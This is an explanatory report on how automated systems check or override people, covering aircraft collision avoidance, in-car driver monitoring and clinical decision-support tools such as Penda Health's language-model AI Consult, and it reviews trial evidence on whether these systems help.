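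Two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002 after the crew of a Tupolev airliner went against a correct instruction from TCAS. This collision-avoidance system coordinates its instructions, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, but leaves the flying to them. A controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. TCAS then told them to climb and told the crew of the other aircraft, a Boeing 757 cargo plane, to descend.

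The Boeing crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev crew kept descending and ignored a later instruction to increase their climb, as Learmount reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the Boeing crew's first TCAS instruction to descend, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators. All 71 people on board both planes died.

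Both aircraft might have been safe if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed the controller and the Boeing had stayed level. The danger arose because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. BFU found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the Tupolev pilots lacked clear guidance on which instruction to follow. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says that a TCAS instruction takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. When a system's instruction can conflict with a human authority's, an organisation has to decide beforehand which takes precedence, because 36 seconds is too little time to work it out.

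### Conditions that favour stronger intervention

Lack of time is the most obvious reason to let a system intervene more strongly. If there is time to consult someone, a weaker intervention can work, but only if that person is available. In Shanghai, 21% of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to an online pharmacist got no answer within the thirty-second limit. An organisation that relies on a second person therefore has to decide what happens when that person doesn't answer.

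A strong response also requires a clear standard that the software applies correctly. Auto GCAS only has to predict whether the aircraft will hit the ground, whereas whether a diagnosis justifies a drug is more debatable. Software can misapply even a numerical limit, as it did with the Shanghai nasal spray. The ordering system's default dose of two sprays meant two per nostril, but the review program counted it as the total for both, so it missed nearly all the overdoses in young children. After pharmacists corrected the rule, monthly flags rose from between two and four to 3,022. If the program had overestimated the dose instead, a block would have stopped correct doses.

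False alarms must become rarer as the response becomes stronger. An organisation can reserve strong responses for a few well-tested rules, or it can delay them, as Auto GCAS does, until an innocent explanation is unlikely. But a delay leaves less room for recovery if the sensor or the manoeuvre fails.

The person may also have information that the system lacks. An unconscious pilot has none to add, so nothing is lost when the system takes over. The 737 MAX crews had other instruments to compare with the faulty sensor. A doctor may see at the bedside that an infection needs immediate treatment. Where people often have such information, they need a quick way to act on it, and they need to know that this option exists.

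The last condition is a safe default state, meaning that the system's action leaves things reasonably safe even when it was unnecessary. A needless climb usually delays a fighter pilot by a few seconds, but a needless push towards the ground soon after take-off can kill everyone on board. For a patient who needs both warfarin and the antibiotic, neither giving nor withholding the drugs is clearly safe.

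The Philadelphia block had a clear standard, and it targeted an interaction that Strom considered one of the very few proven to matter. But the doctors often had information that the software lacked, and withholding a drug was not a safe default. After the trial, the hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

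## Monitoring drivers

A new car may respond to one driver in almost every way described above, from showing a message on the display to taking over the controls. Its monitoring system checks for distraction and drowsiness. Official US figures link them to about 3,900 road deaths in 2023. Both are hard to confirm after a crash, so the true number may be nearer 16,000, according to estimates cited in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025). All three authors work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund.

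### From a face to a judgement

A typical system has a small camera facing the driver and infrared lamps that light the face at night and shine through most sunglasses. In each frame, software locates the head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and measures the gap between the eyelids. Because everybody blinks and checks mirrors, the system times how long the eyes stay closed or off the road.

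The *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) from Euro NCAP, the programme that gives European cars their safety stars, distinguishes two ways that drivers look away. In "owl" movement the driver turns the whole head, while in "lizard" movement the driver moves mainly the eyes and keeps the face towards the road. A system that tracked only the head would miss lizard movement, such as when a driver reads a phone held against the steering wheel.

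Driver monitoring systems detect sleep by tracking the eyelids. Under the Euro NCAP protocol, eyes closed for one to two seconds indicate a microsleep, three seconds indicate sleep, and six seconds indicate an unresponsive driver. The system must work for drivers whose eyelids are 6 to 12 millimetres apart when open. If it used the same limit for everyone, it would classify some alert drivers as drowsy, so it helps to measure each driver's normal gap first.

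Drowsiness short of sleep is harder to define. European standards use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate their own sleepiness. Level 8 means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. The software has to infer the rating a driver would give, without asking. Cheaper systems infer fatigue from erratic steering or drifting within the lane instead of watching the driver.

These systems all measure behaviour. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) points out that nothing on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. Someone who stares at the road while planning dinner will look attentive to them.

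Warnings usually become stronger if the driver doesn't respond. In Subaru's DriverFocus system, a distracted driver hears three beeps and sees a message to keep their eyes on the road. A drowsy driver first hears one beep with advice to take a break, then five beeps with a message to stay alert, and finally beeping that continues until their eyes open. To avoid false alarms, the system turns off the distraction warning while the turn signal is on or the car is in reverse.

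### The European rules

Since 7 July 2026, every new car and van in the EU has needed a distraction warning system, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The technical requirements, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), define distraction narrowly, as looking for too long at a zone that begins 30 degrees below the driver's eye level and includes the lap and footwells. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. In 3.5 seconds, a car covers 49 metres at 50 km/h and 126 metres at 130 km/h.

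The zone excludes the windscreen and windows, so the rule doesn't require a warning for a driver who stares out of a side window, though carmakers may add one. The warning must be visible and either audible or felt, for example as a vibration. It may intensify until the driver looks up.

A separate EU rule has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024. Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues explain in *Safety use case analysis and likely benefits of DMS* that carmakers may base the warnings on steering instead of a camera, and that the system need not activate below 70 km/h.

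Euro NCAP's protocol is voluntary, but a car now needs driver monitoring to earn five stars. The protocol requires considerably more than the EU distraction rule does.

| | EU distraction rule | Euro NCAP protocol, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Downward gaze for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds from 20 km/h | Gaze away from the road for 3 to 4 seconds, from 20 km/h |
| Repeated short glances | No requirement | A total of 10 seconds away within 30 seconds |
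| Response to distraction | Warnings | Warnings, earlier collision warnings or braking, and more sensitive lane support |
| Unresponsive driver | No requirement beyond warnings | The car slows to a safe stop or to below 10 km/h |
| Switching it off | Allowed, but it comes back on at the next start | Takes more than a single push of a button, and it comes back on at the next start |

Euro NCAP awards 25 points for driver monitoring, 17.5 for interventions and 7.5 for warnings. Once a driver has looked away for a second, well before any distraction warning is due, the car has to make its collision system more sensitive. The collision warning or the automatic brakes must then activate at least 0.2 seconds earlier than they would for an attentive driver, which is just under three metres at 50 km/h. The driver may never notice the change and can't manually restore the normal setting.

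This is a sensible use of the threshold rule, since needlessly sensitive brakes do almost no harm unless they engage without cause, while the driver hears every needless beep. For glances at the mirrors, which are part of driving, the protocol gives points for added sensitivity but none for a warning. Once a driver has acknowledged the first distraction warning of a trip, a car that also intervenes may suppress the later ones.

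The car takes over only when the driver stops responding. It gives a distinct warning and, within five seconds, begins to control its own speed and steering. It then slows down while staying in its lane and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead. To check this, Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) has a test driver keep his eyes shut for at least 13 seconds.

The EU and Euro NCAP also differ in the faces they use for testing. An EU spot check needs only one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. Euro NCAP requires carmakers to show that the system works for drivers aged about 16 to 80, for all skin tones, and for people with long beards or face masks. Its own test driver wears a randomly chosen accessory. Euro NCAP allows the system to stop working if the driver has very dark sunglasses or a fringe over the eyes, as long as the driver gets a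 notice within ten seconds.

### Fewer fatigue events, but what about crashes?

The largest reported effect on fatigue comes from a 2017 study of an Australian trucking company. The study used company records from 2011 to 2015, covering 342 trucks and almost 80 million kilometres. When a camera detected signs of fatigue, such as eyes closed for 1.5 seconds, a trained observer watched a three-second video to confirm the event. At first, the system only recorded these events. In the second period, it also sounded an alarm and vibrated the driver's seat. In the third, the company also learned of each confirmed event, so a dispatcher could talk to the driver and suggest a break or send a replacement.

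Adjusted for hours driven, fatigue events fell by 66% with in-cab warnings alone and by 94% when the employer was also told. Telling the employer eliminated about five-sixths of the events that remained after the warnings.

The study is old and has several weaknesses. Its three periods followed one another, without random assignment of trucks, so other changes in how the company managed its drivers could account for part of the fall. Only 16 trucks supplied the baseline, although those 16 showed similar reductions of 69% and 97%. The researchers did not know who was driving, and they counted fatigue events, not crashes. A driver whose sunglasses blocked the infrared light could have dropped out of the count while still just as tired. Seeing Machines, the system's manufacturer, paid for the study, and one author had become its chief scientific officer for human factors.

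Fitzharris and colleagues review two other field studies, which found smaller effects. Among 373 van drivers in Ireland, warnings cut distraction events by more than 50% for half of the drivers, but had little effect on phone use or fatigue. In an Australian trial with 21 drivers, fatigue events were 55% lower and hard braking was 48% lower with the alarms on than off.

Evidence on crashes is much thinner. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, studied insurance claims for Mazdas in *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025). Cars with automatic braking and lane-keeping features had 30% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than cars without them. When the package also included an attention alert, the reduction was 23%. The alert brought no measurable benefit, though it is unlikely to have made anyone drive worse.

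One reason may be that the alert was rarely active. It activates only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph and may not work without clear lane markings, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). It also infers fatigue from a camera that faces the road, with no camera on the driver, so the result is weak evidence about systems that track the eyes.

Samsara, which sells dashboard cameras to fleets, reports a far larger effect. Large fleets using its full package of driver-facing cameras, alerts and coaching cut their crash rate by 73% over 30 months, compared with 37% for its large fleets overall, according to Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras*. Samsara compared its own customers, without a control group. Companies that buy the full package probably care more about safety to begin with, and the coaching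 may matter more than the camera.

Such cameras may also miss a lot of unsafe driving. In *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing*, Camden, Soccolich and colleagues (2023) had a driver make phone calls, text and follow too closely on a test track with three brands of camera. The Samsara and Lytx cameras usually gave no alert for these behaviours. Motive's did best, but Motive paid for the test, which used only one driver.

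Nobody has published a field trial of the full Euro NCAP combination of warnings and interventions. Fitzharris and colleagues therefore assume in their cost-benefit analysis that it would be 70% effective against serious-injury crashes involving distraction or drowsiness, which they put at 39% of all serious-injury crashes. On that assumption, the benefits are 2.8 times the costs. One of the paper's authors works for Seeing Machines. Because the analysis assumes that the technology is effective, it can't show that it is, although Monash University's press release about the paper, *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries*, quotes the lead author as saying that it does.

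The economic case is still stronger than this suggests. The ratio of 2.8 compares one year's savings with the one-time cost of equipping every car and van in the Australian state of Victoria. On the same figures, a system only 5% effective would pay for itself in about five years, before discounting. Even a small reduction in crashes would therefore justify the cost of monitoring, but the Mazda result suggests that some products may not reduce crashes at all.

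### The car supervises its supervisor

Many cars can now steer and keep their distance from other traffic by themselves, as long as the driver watches the road and is ready to take over. This is called partial automation, and it reverses roles twice, because the person supervises the car's driving while the car supervises the person.

The car has to monitor the driver because people are poor at supervising partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 29 volunteers who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with partial automation on than off, and one group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. Driver monitoring is thus partly a remedy for a problem that the automation creates. There is also little sign of a compensating benefit,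 since IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

Mueller and colleagues studied how drivers adapt to that remedy. They lent 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 each for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked attention by detecting whether the driver was applying force to the steering wheel. If not, the screen showed a grey icon and a flashing blue light. The icon then turned red and a tone sounded, followed by a double tone. Finally, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down, and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

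The 14 drivers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, about one every three miles. Only 72 went beyond the first reminder, and 16 ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

Video recordings show that, around the time of the alerts, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel, which suggests that the fall in escalations didn't come from improved attention. Drivers had learned how long they could do this before a reminder came, and how quickly a nudge of the wheel would cancel it. The reminders were also poor evidence of inattention, since about half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

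The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 14 drivers and 72 escalations. Nudging the wheel also wouldn't stop a warning from a camera-based system, but drivers can learn a camera's timing too. Under the EU rule, a driver who glances up before 3.5 seconds have passed may reset the timer, depending on how short a glance the carmaker's software ignores. Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds looking away in any 30 makes this harder.

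When a driver falls asleep, Euro NCAP accepts switching on lane centring and adaptive cruise control as an intervention, even though both functions need an attentive person to supervise them. This is presumably better than letting the car drift off the road, but nobody is supervising the car while the driver sleeps. Fitzharris and colleagues know of no evidence on how well the intervention works.

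### Will drivers leave it on?

Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with DriverFocus, and 87% said they had the system on every time or most times they drove. Most of those who used it thought it made them safer drivers, and 19% believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash.

These figures probably don't represent drivers in general. Subaru invited 200,000 owners, but only 1.7% completed the survey, and most of those were men over 60. Subaru also helped design the questions. Owners had to confirm that their car had the system, which may have excluded some who had paid it little attention.

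Many owners reported false alarms, most often when changing lanes (mentioned by 52%) or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls (37%). IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) suggests that drivers misunderstand what should trigger an alert, and that those changing lanes had probably not used the turn signal. This explanation is reasonable for the radio, since the driver was looking away from the road. It is less convincing for lane changes, because a driver who looks over her shoulder before changing lanes is doing the right thing, even if she forgot to signal.

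False alarms about drowsiness are hard to avoid because drowsiness is rare. Cox and colleagues cite a study that found visible distraction in nearly 52% of ordinary driving segments and visible drowsiness in under 2%. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for both, about 95% of its distraction alerts would be right, but only about 27% of its drowsiness alerts would be. Among Subaru owners who had received a drowsiness alert, 81% said they had got one when they weren't drowsy. Some may have been wrong, since people are poor judges of how close they are to sleep. Another 12% said an alert had come when they were about to fall asleep, and those alerts could justify many false ones.

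Other products may be much more irritating than Subaru's. The British magazine What Car? tested six new cars with systems that meet the EU rule and judged half of the systems so intrusive that drivers would probably turn them off, according to Highways News' *UK drivers likely to shut off ‘intrusive’ EU-mandated features*. The Leapmotor and MG systems gave the most false distraction alerts, while the reviewers praised Mazda's. The reviewers did not measure whether owners turn the systems off, but HLDI cites an IIHS finding that a large majority of Mazda drivers with a speed-limit alert tended to disable its sound.

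Drivers who switch monitoring off may be the ones who need it most. Only 4% of the Subaru owners had turned it off in their personal settings, and their main complaint was too many alerts. Cox and colleagues note that people who get many alerts are likely to benefit most from the system. If the 13% who don't regularly use it were three times as likely as the others to crash because of inattention, they would account for 31% of such crashes.

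A monitoring system that is harder to switch off can still annoy drivers, so Euro NCAP also has its test drivers note irrelevant alerts on public roads, and it can withhold points for serious problems with driver acceptance. IIHS suggests starting with an unobtrusive vibration and adding sound only after repeated signs of inattention or clear evidence of danger.

A driver who leaves the system on still has to decide how to respond to a warning to rest. A dispatcher could help the Australian truck drivers decide, but private drivers have no dispatcher. The EU rule also forbids the distraction system from identifying the driver and requires it to work as a closed loop, retaining only the data it needs. These limits address some of the unease about cabin cameras reported in The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* (2026). They also make it harder to use the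 arrangement that worked best in the trucks, where somebody else learned that the driver was falling asleep, in private cars.

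## Checking clinicians' decisions

Hospitals and clinics use two kinds of software to check clinicians' decisions. Rule-based checkers, such as those in Shanghai and Yuyao, compare each order with a list of rules. Model-based checkers use more of the patient's record and estimate whether something is wrong. Some calculate a risk score for a single condition, and others examine images, as in breast screening. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can process free-text notes and comment on a whole visit, from the clinician's questions to the choice of treatment.

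A pharmacist can look up why a rule raised an alert, but rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has used both rules and a language model. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added decision trees to its record software to remind clinicians how to treat some common conditions. Within a year, adherence to guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. Large gaps remained in history-taking, diagnosis and the management of less standard cases. In 2024, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model, to cover these gaps.

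### How AI Consult works

The first version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from this period. The guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but the reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 encounters, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft. An earlier audit of 100 cases by Penda's own staff had found no harmful advice. At the physicians' rate, it should have found about eight instances, so the two groups probably had different standards for harm.

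Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The software now runs a check whenever a clinician fills in and leaves a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. It sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, with a prompt that summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

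A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks an alert that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert, for critical problems, opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change anything or give a reason.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an AI tool's alert about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, who was treating him, thought he had a cold, but the alert recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

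Penda had to experiment with the timing of the checks. It first considered running them when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take it back. Penda set the threshold for alerts mostly by rewording the prompt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history initially triggered too many, so Penda relaxed that standard. It added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

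### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly selected half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

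Clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. From March onwards, those with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in history-taking and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57% to 49%. For diagnosis, the share fell from about 35% to 29%. The tool prevented many errors, but the physicians still found fault with the treatment in about half of the visits where clinicians had AI Consult.

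The physicians also rated visits by the colour of the last check. The table shows the share of visits with an error in each part of the work, including visits where the clinician couldn't see the colour.

| Part of the visit | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Choice of tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
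| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours were informative about treatment and diagnosis, but almost uninformative about the choice of tests. The physicians found an error in a third of the visits where the last treatment check was green, so a clinician who takes the tick as approval risks an omission error.

The physicians' ratings are uncertain. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained an error. They saw the notes but not the patient, so they could not tell whether a clinician was treating patients better or only documenting more. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

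### Red alerts left unresolved, and two deaths

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one red result still in place, which it called the "left in red" rate. In the first month the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the alerts to clinicians made almost no difference. Some clinicians didn't know how important the red alerts were, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect their medicine. The software was also slow when many clinicians used it at once.

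Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It also appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told each clinician how her rate compared with her peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. In the first month, before this campaign, diagnostic errors had fallen by only 6% and treatment errors by 4%, and neither reduction was statistically significant. The later results therefore show the combined effect of the software and the campaign, and a clinic that installs only the software may see much smaller reductions in errors.

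The left-in-red rate is useful but imperfect. A red result can remain because the clinician never saw the alert, ignored it, or had a good reason to disagree. One clinician complained that she got red alerts for prescribing injections even after she had written that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down. A clinician who wants a better score can also clear some alerts by writing more. Notes became longer in the AI group, though the physicians' ratings suggest that the improvement went beyond length.

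Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about patients in the other group. Two of these patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. It produced red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but this was early in the first month, when such alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

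Korom and colleagues judge that the clinicians might have prevented both deaths if they had seen the advice and acted on it. The content of the alerts supports this, but their red colour alone would not, since about 45% of all visits at the start of the study produced a red result. In three other reports from the AI group, including one about a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, the software failed to suggest a safer course. None of the 12 reports attributed harm to the advice itself, but staff file reports only about problems they notice.

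### The randomized trial

A trial to test whether patients benefit began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide most of Penda's care, to work with or without AI Consult. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients at 16 clinics.

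The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group each patient was in judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The raw failure rate was higher in the AI group, but the adjustment reverses this because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted estimate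 is the better one, but its 95% confidence interval, from 45% lower to 8% higher, is still compatible with no effect.

Six Kenyan family physicians also assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult as without it. The improvement was less clear in decisions that researchers could count directly, with no significant difference in correct antibiotic use for fever, in prescribing malaria drugs without a positive test, or in diagnosing and treating high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they don't rule out an improvement. The software also let officers copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the better ratings may reflect the model's wording more than a change in care.

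The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests that officers often should have followed the advice more closely. However, an officer who has examined the patient may have reasons they did not record in the notes.

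### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but a much smaller benefit would still be worthwhile. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and all errors were equally dangerous, the 13% fall in errors from the first study would reduce failures from 2% to about 1.7%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 130,000 patients, if the trial's other assumptions held. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

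Many errors in primary care make no difference within two weeks. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many common conditions clear up by themselves. A child with a cold usually recovers with or without a needless antibiotic. Untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years, so a 14-day trial would miss most of the benefit of detecting it. Some treatments also fail for reasons outside the clinic, such as when a patient can't afford to finish the medicine.

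Patients' reactions are also an unreliable guide to the quality of a decision. In the first study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they expected.

The control group may also have benefited from the tool. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they had learned, and some officers in the control group may have used AI Consult in the first study. Because of its regular audits and feedback, Penda probably had less room to improve than a weaker clinic.

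Another explanation is that the decisions improved less than the notes did. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with less training than a doctor examined each patient and wrote a plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, provided the actual care, and later graded both plans without knowing which was which.

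The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the feedback had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine, but they included more useless tests. Laboratory results showed a similar pattern. The feedback led the health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. It also led them to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative.

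Academic doctors then reviewed the records of 59 of these patients without having met them. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The clinic's physicians found a drop of about 4 points for the same patients, which was not statistically significant. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right to give the model more credit, particularly for its advice on high blood pressure. But they, like the model, had only the notes and lacked any information the notes left out.

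The Nigerian study shows that ratings of notes can exaggerate improvements in care. But it used a different tool and less experienced staff, so it doesn't show that the gains in Kenya were limited to the notes. AI Consult probably prevents some real errors, but its benefit to patients is still unproven.

The model costs about $0.04 per patient, so it would be worthwhile even if it prevented few treatment failures. If the trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients were correct, preventing each one would cost about $8, excluding coaching, software and staff time. There is therefore a reasonable case for using the model while collecting better evidence, provided that the alerts do no harm.

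### When a correct alert may do harm

Alerts about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, show why even accurate alerts need to be tested for harm. The condition often causes no symptoms, and clinicians record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it. A simple rule can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Many hospitals therefore introduced automatic alerts, assuming that earlier recognition would help and that the alerts were unlikely to do harm.

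Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested that assumption on 6,030 patients at six US hospitals. For a random half of the patients, a pop-up alert appeared when a clinician opened the record. It offered a link to suggested tests but no advice specific to the patient. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. In each group, 8.9% died.

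The overall figures hid a difference between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly lower with alerts, though not significantly. The safety board's interim checks did not separate the results by hospital, so they could not have shown this.

The researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Clinicians who saw the alerts ordered intravenous fluids somewhat more often, but neither the fluids nor the number of other alerts accounted for the difference. The pop-ups may have distracted clinicians from more urgent work, or led them to act when waiting would have been better. Chance probably exaggerated the effect, because one extra death for every 14 patients is a lot for a message that barely changed treatment, and the researchers compared teaching with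 non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the data. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis, but they still concluded from it that they had been wrong to assume minimal risk, the assumption that had allowed them to run the trial without patients' consent.

Later alerts gave more specific advice. In a second randomized trial, Wilson's group sent alerts only for patients taking drugs that could worsen their kidney injury. Clinicians stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better, according to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022).

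*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, including both of these trials. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). They were associated with a 9% lower risk that the injury would get worse, or 15% lower when they came with recommendations for care. Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to receive dialysis, which could mean either that they were overtreated or that patients without alerts missed treatment they needed.

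Some of this evidence comes from studies without random assignment, which tend to favour alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a 2024 trial report, reports that seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies had found better patient outcomes, while the three randomized trials had been less encouraging. There is no strong evidence that these alerts reduce deaths, though telling clinicians what to do seems to work better than only telling them that something is wrong.

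### A sepsis warning that may follow the doctor

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs fast treatment, so an early warning could be valuable. Epic built a sepsis model into its hospital record software, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at Michigan Medicine tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the first a higher risk score 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Guessing would achieve 50%.

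Part of the gap came from different definitions. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. The researchers also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened, since a warning at that point is of little use. Epic (2021) responded by citing an independent study in which the system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Both findings could be true, since a score with mediocre accuracy might still speed up treatment in a hospital that responds to it well.

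In a later study, the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and may start antibiotics, and those orders enter the record. A model that relies on those orders can raise the score of a patient the doctor is already worried about and miss a patient nobody suspects. It would then look accurate on past records but provide little independent check on the doctor.

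Performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Researchers at the US hospital group Northwell Health have since reviewed 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, according to TechTarget.

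The 2021 figures are for software from 2018 and 2019, so a current version may perform differently. A hospital can test its version by running it silently, as Penda did with AI Consult, and counting only the warnings that come before a clinician has acted.

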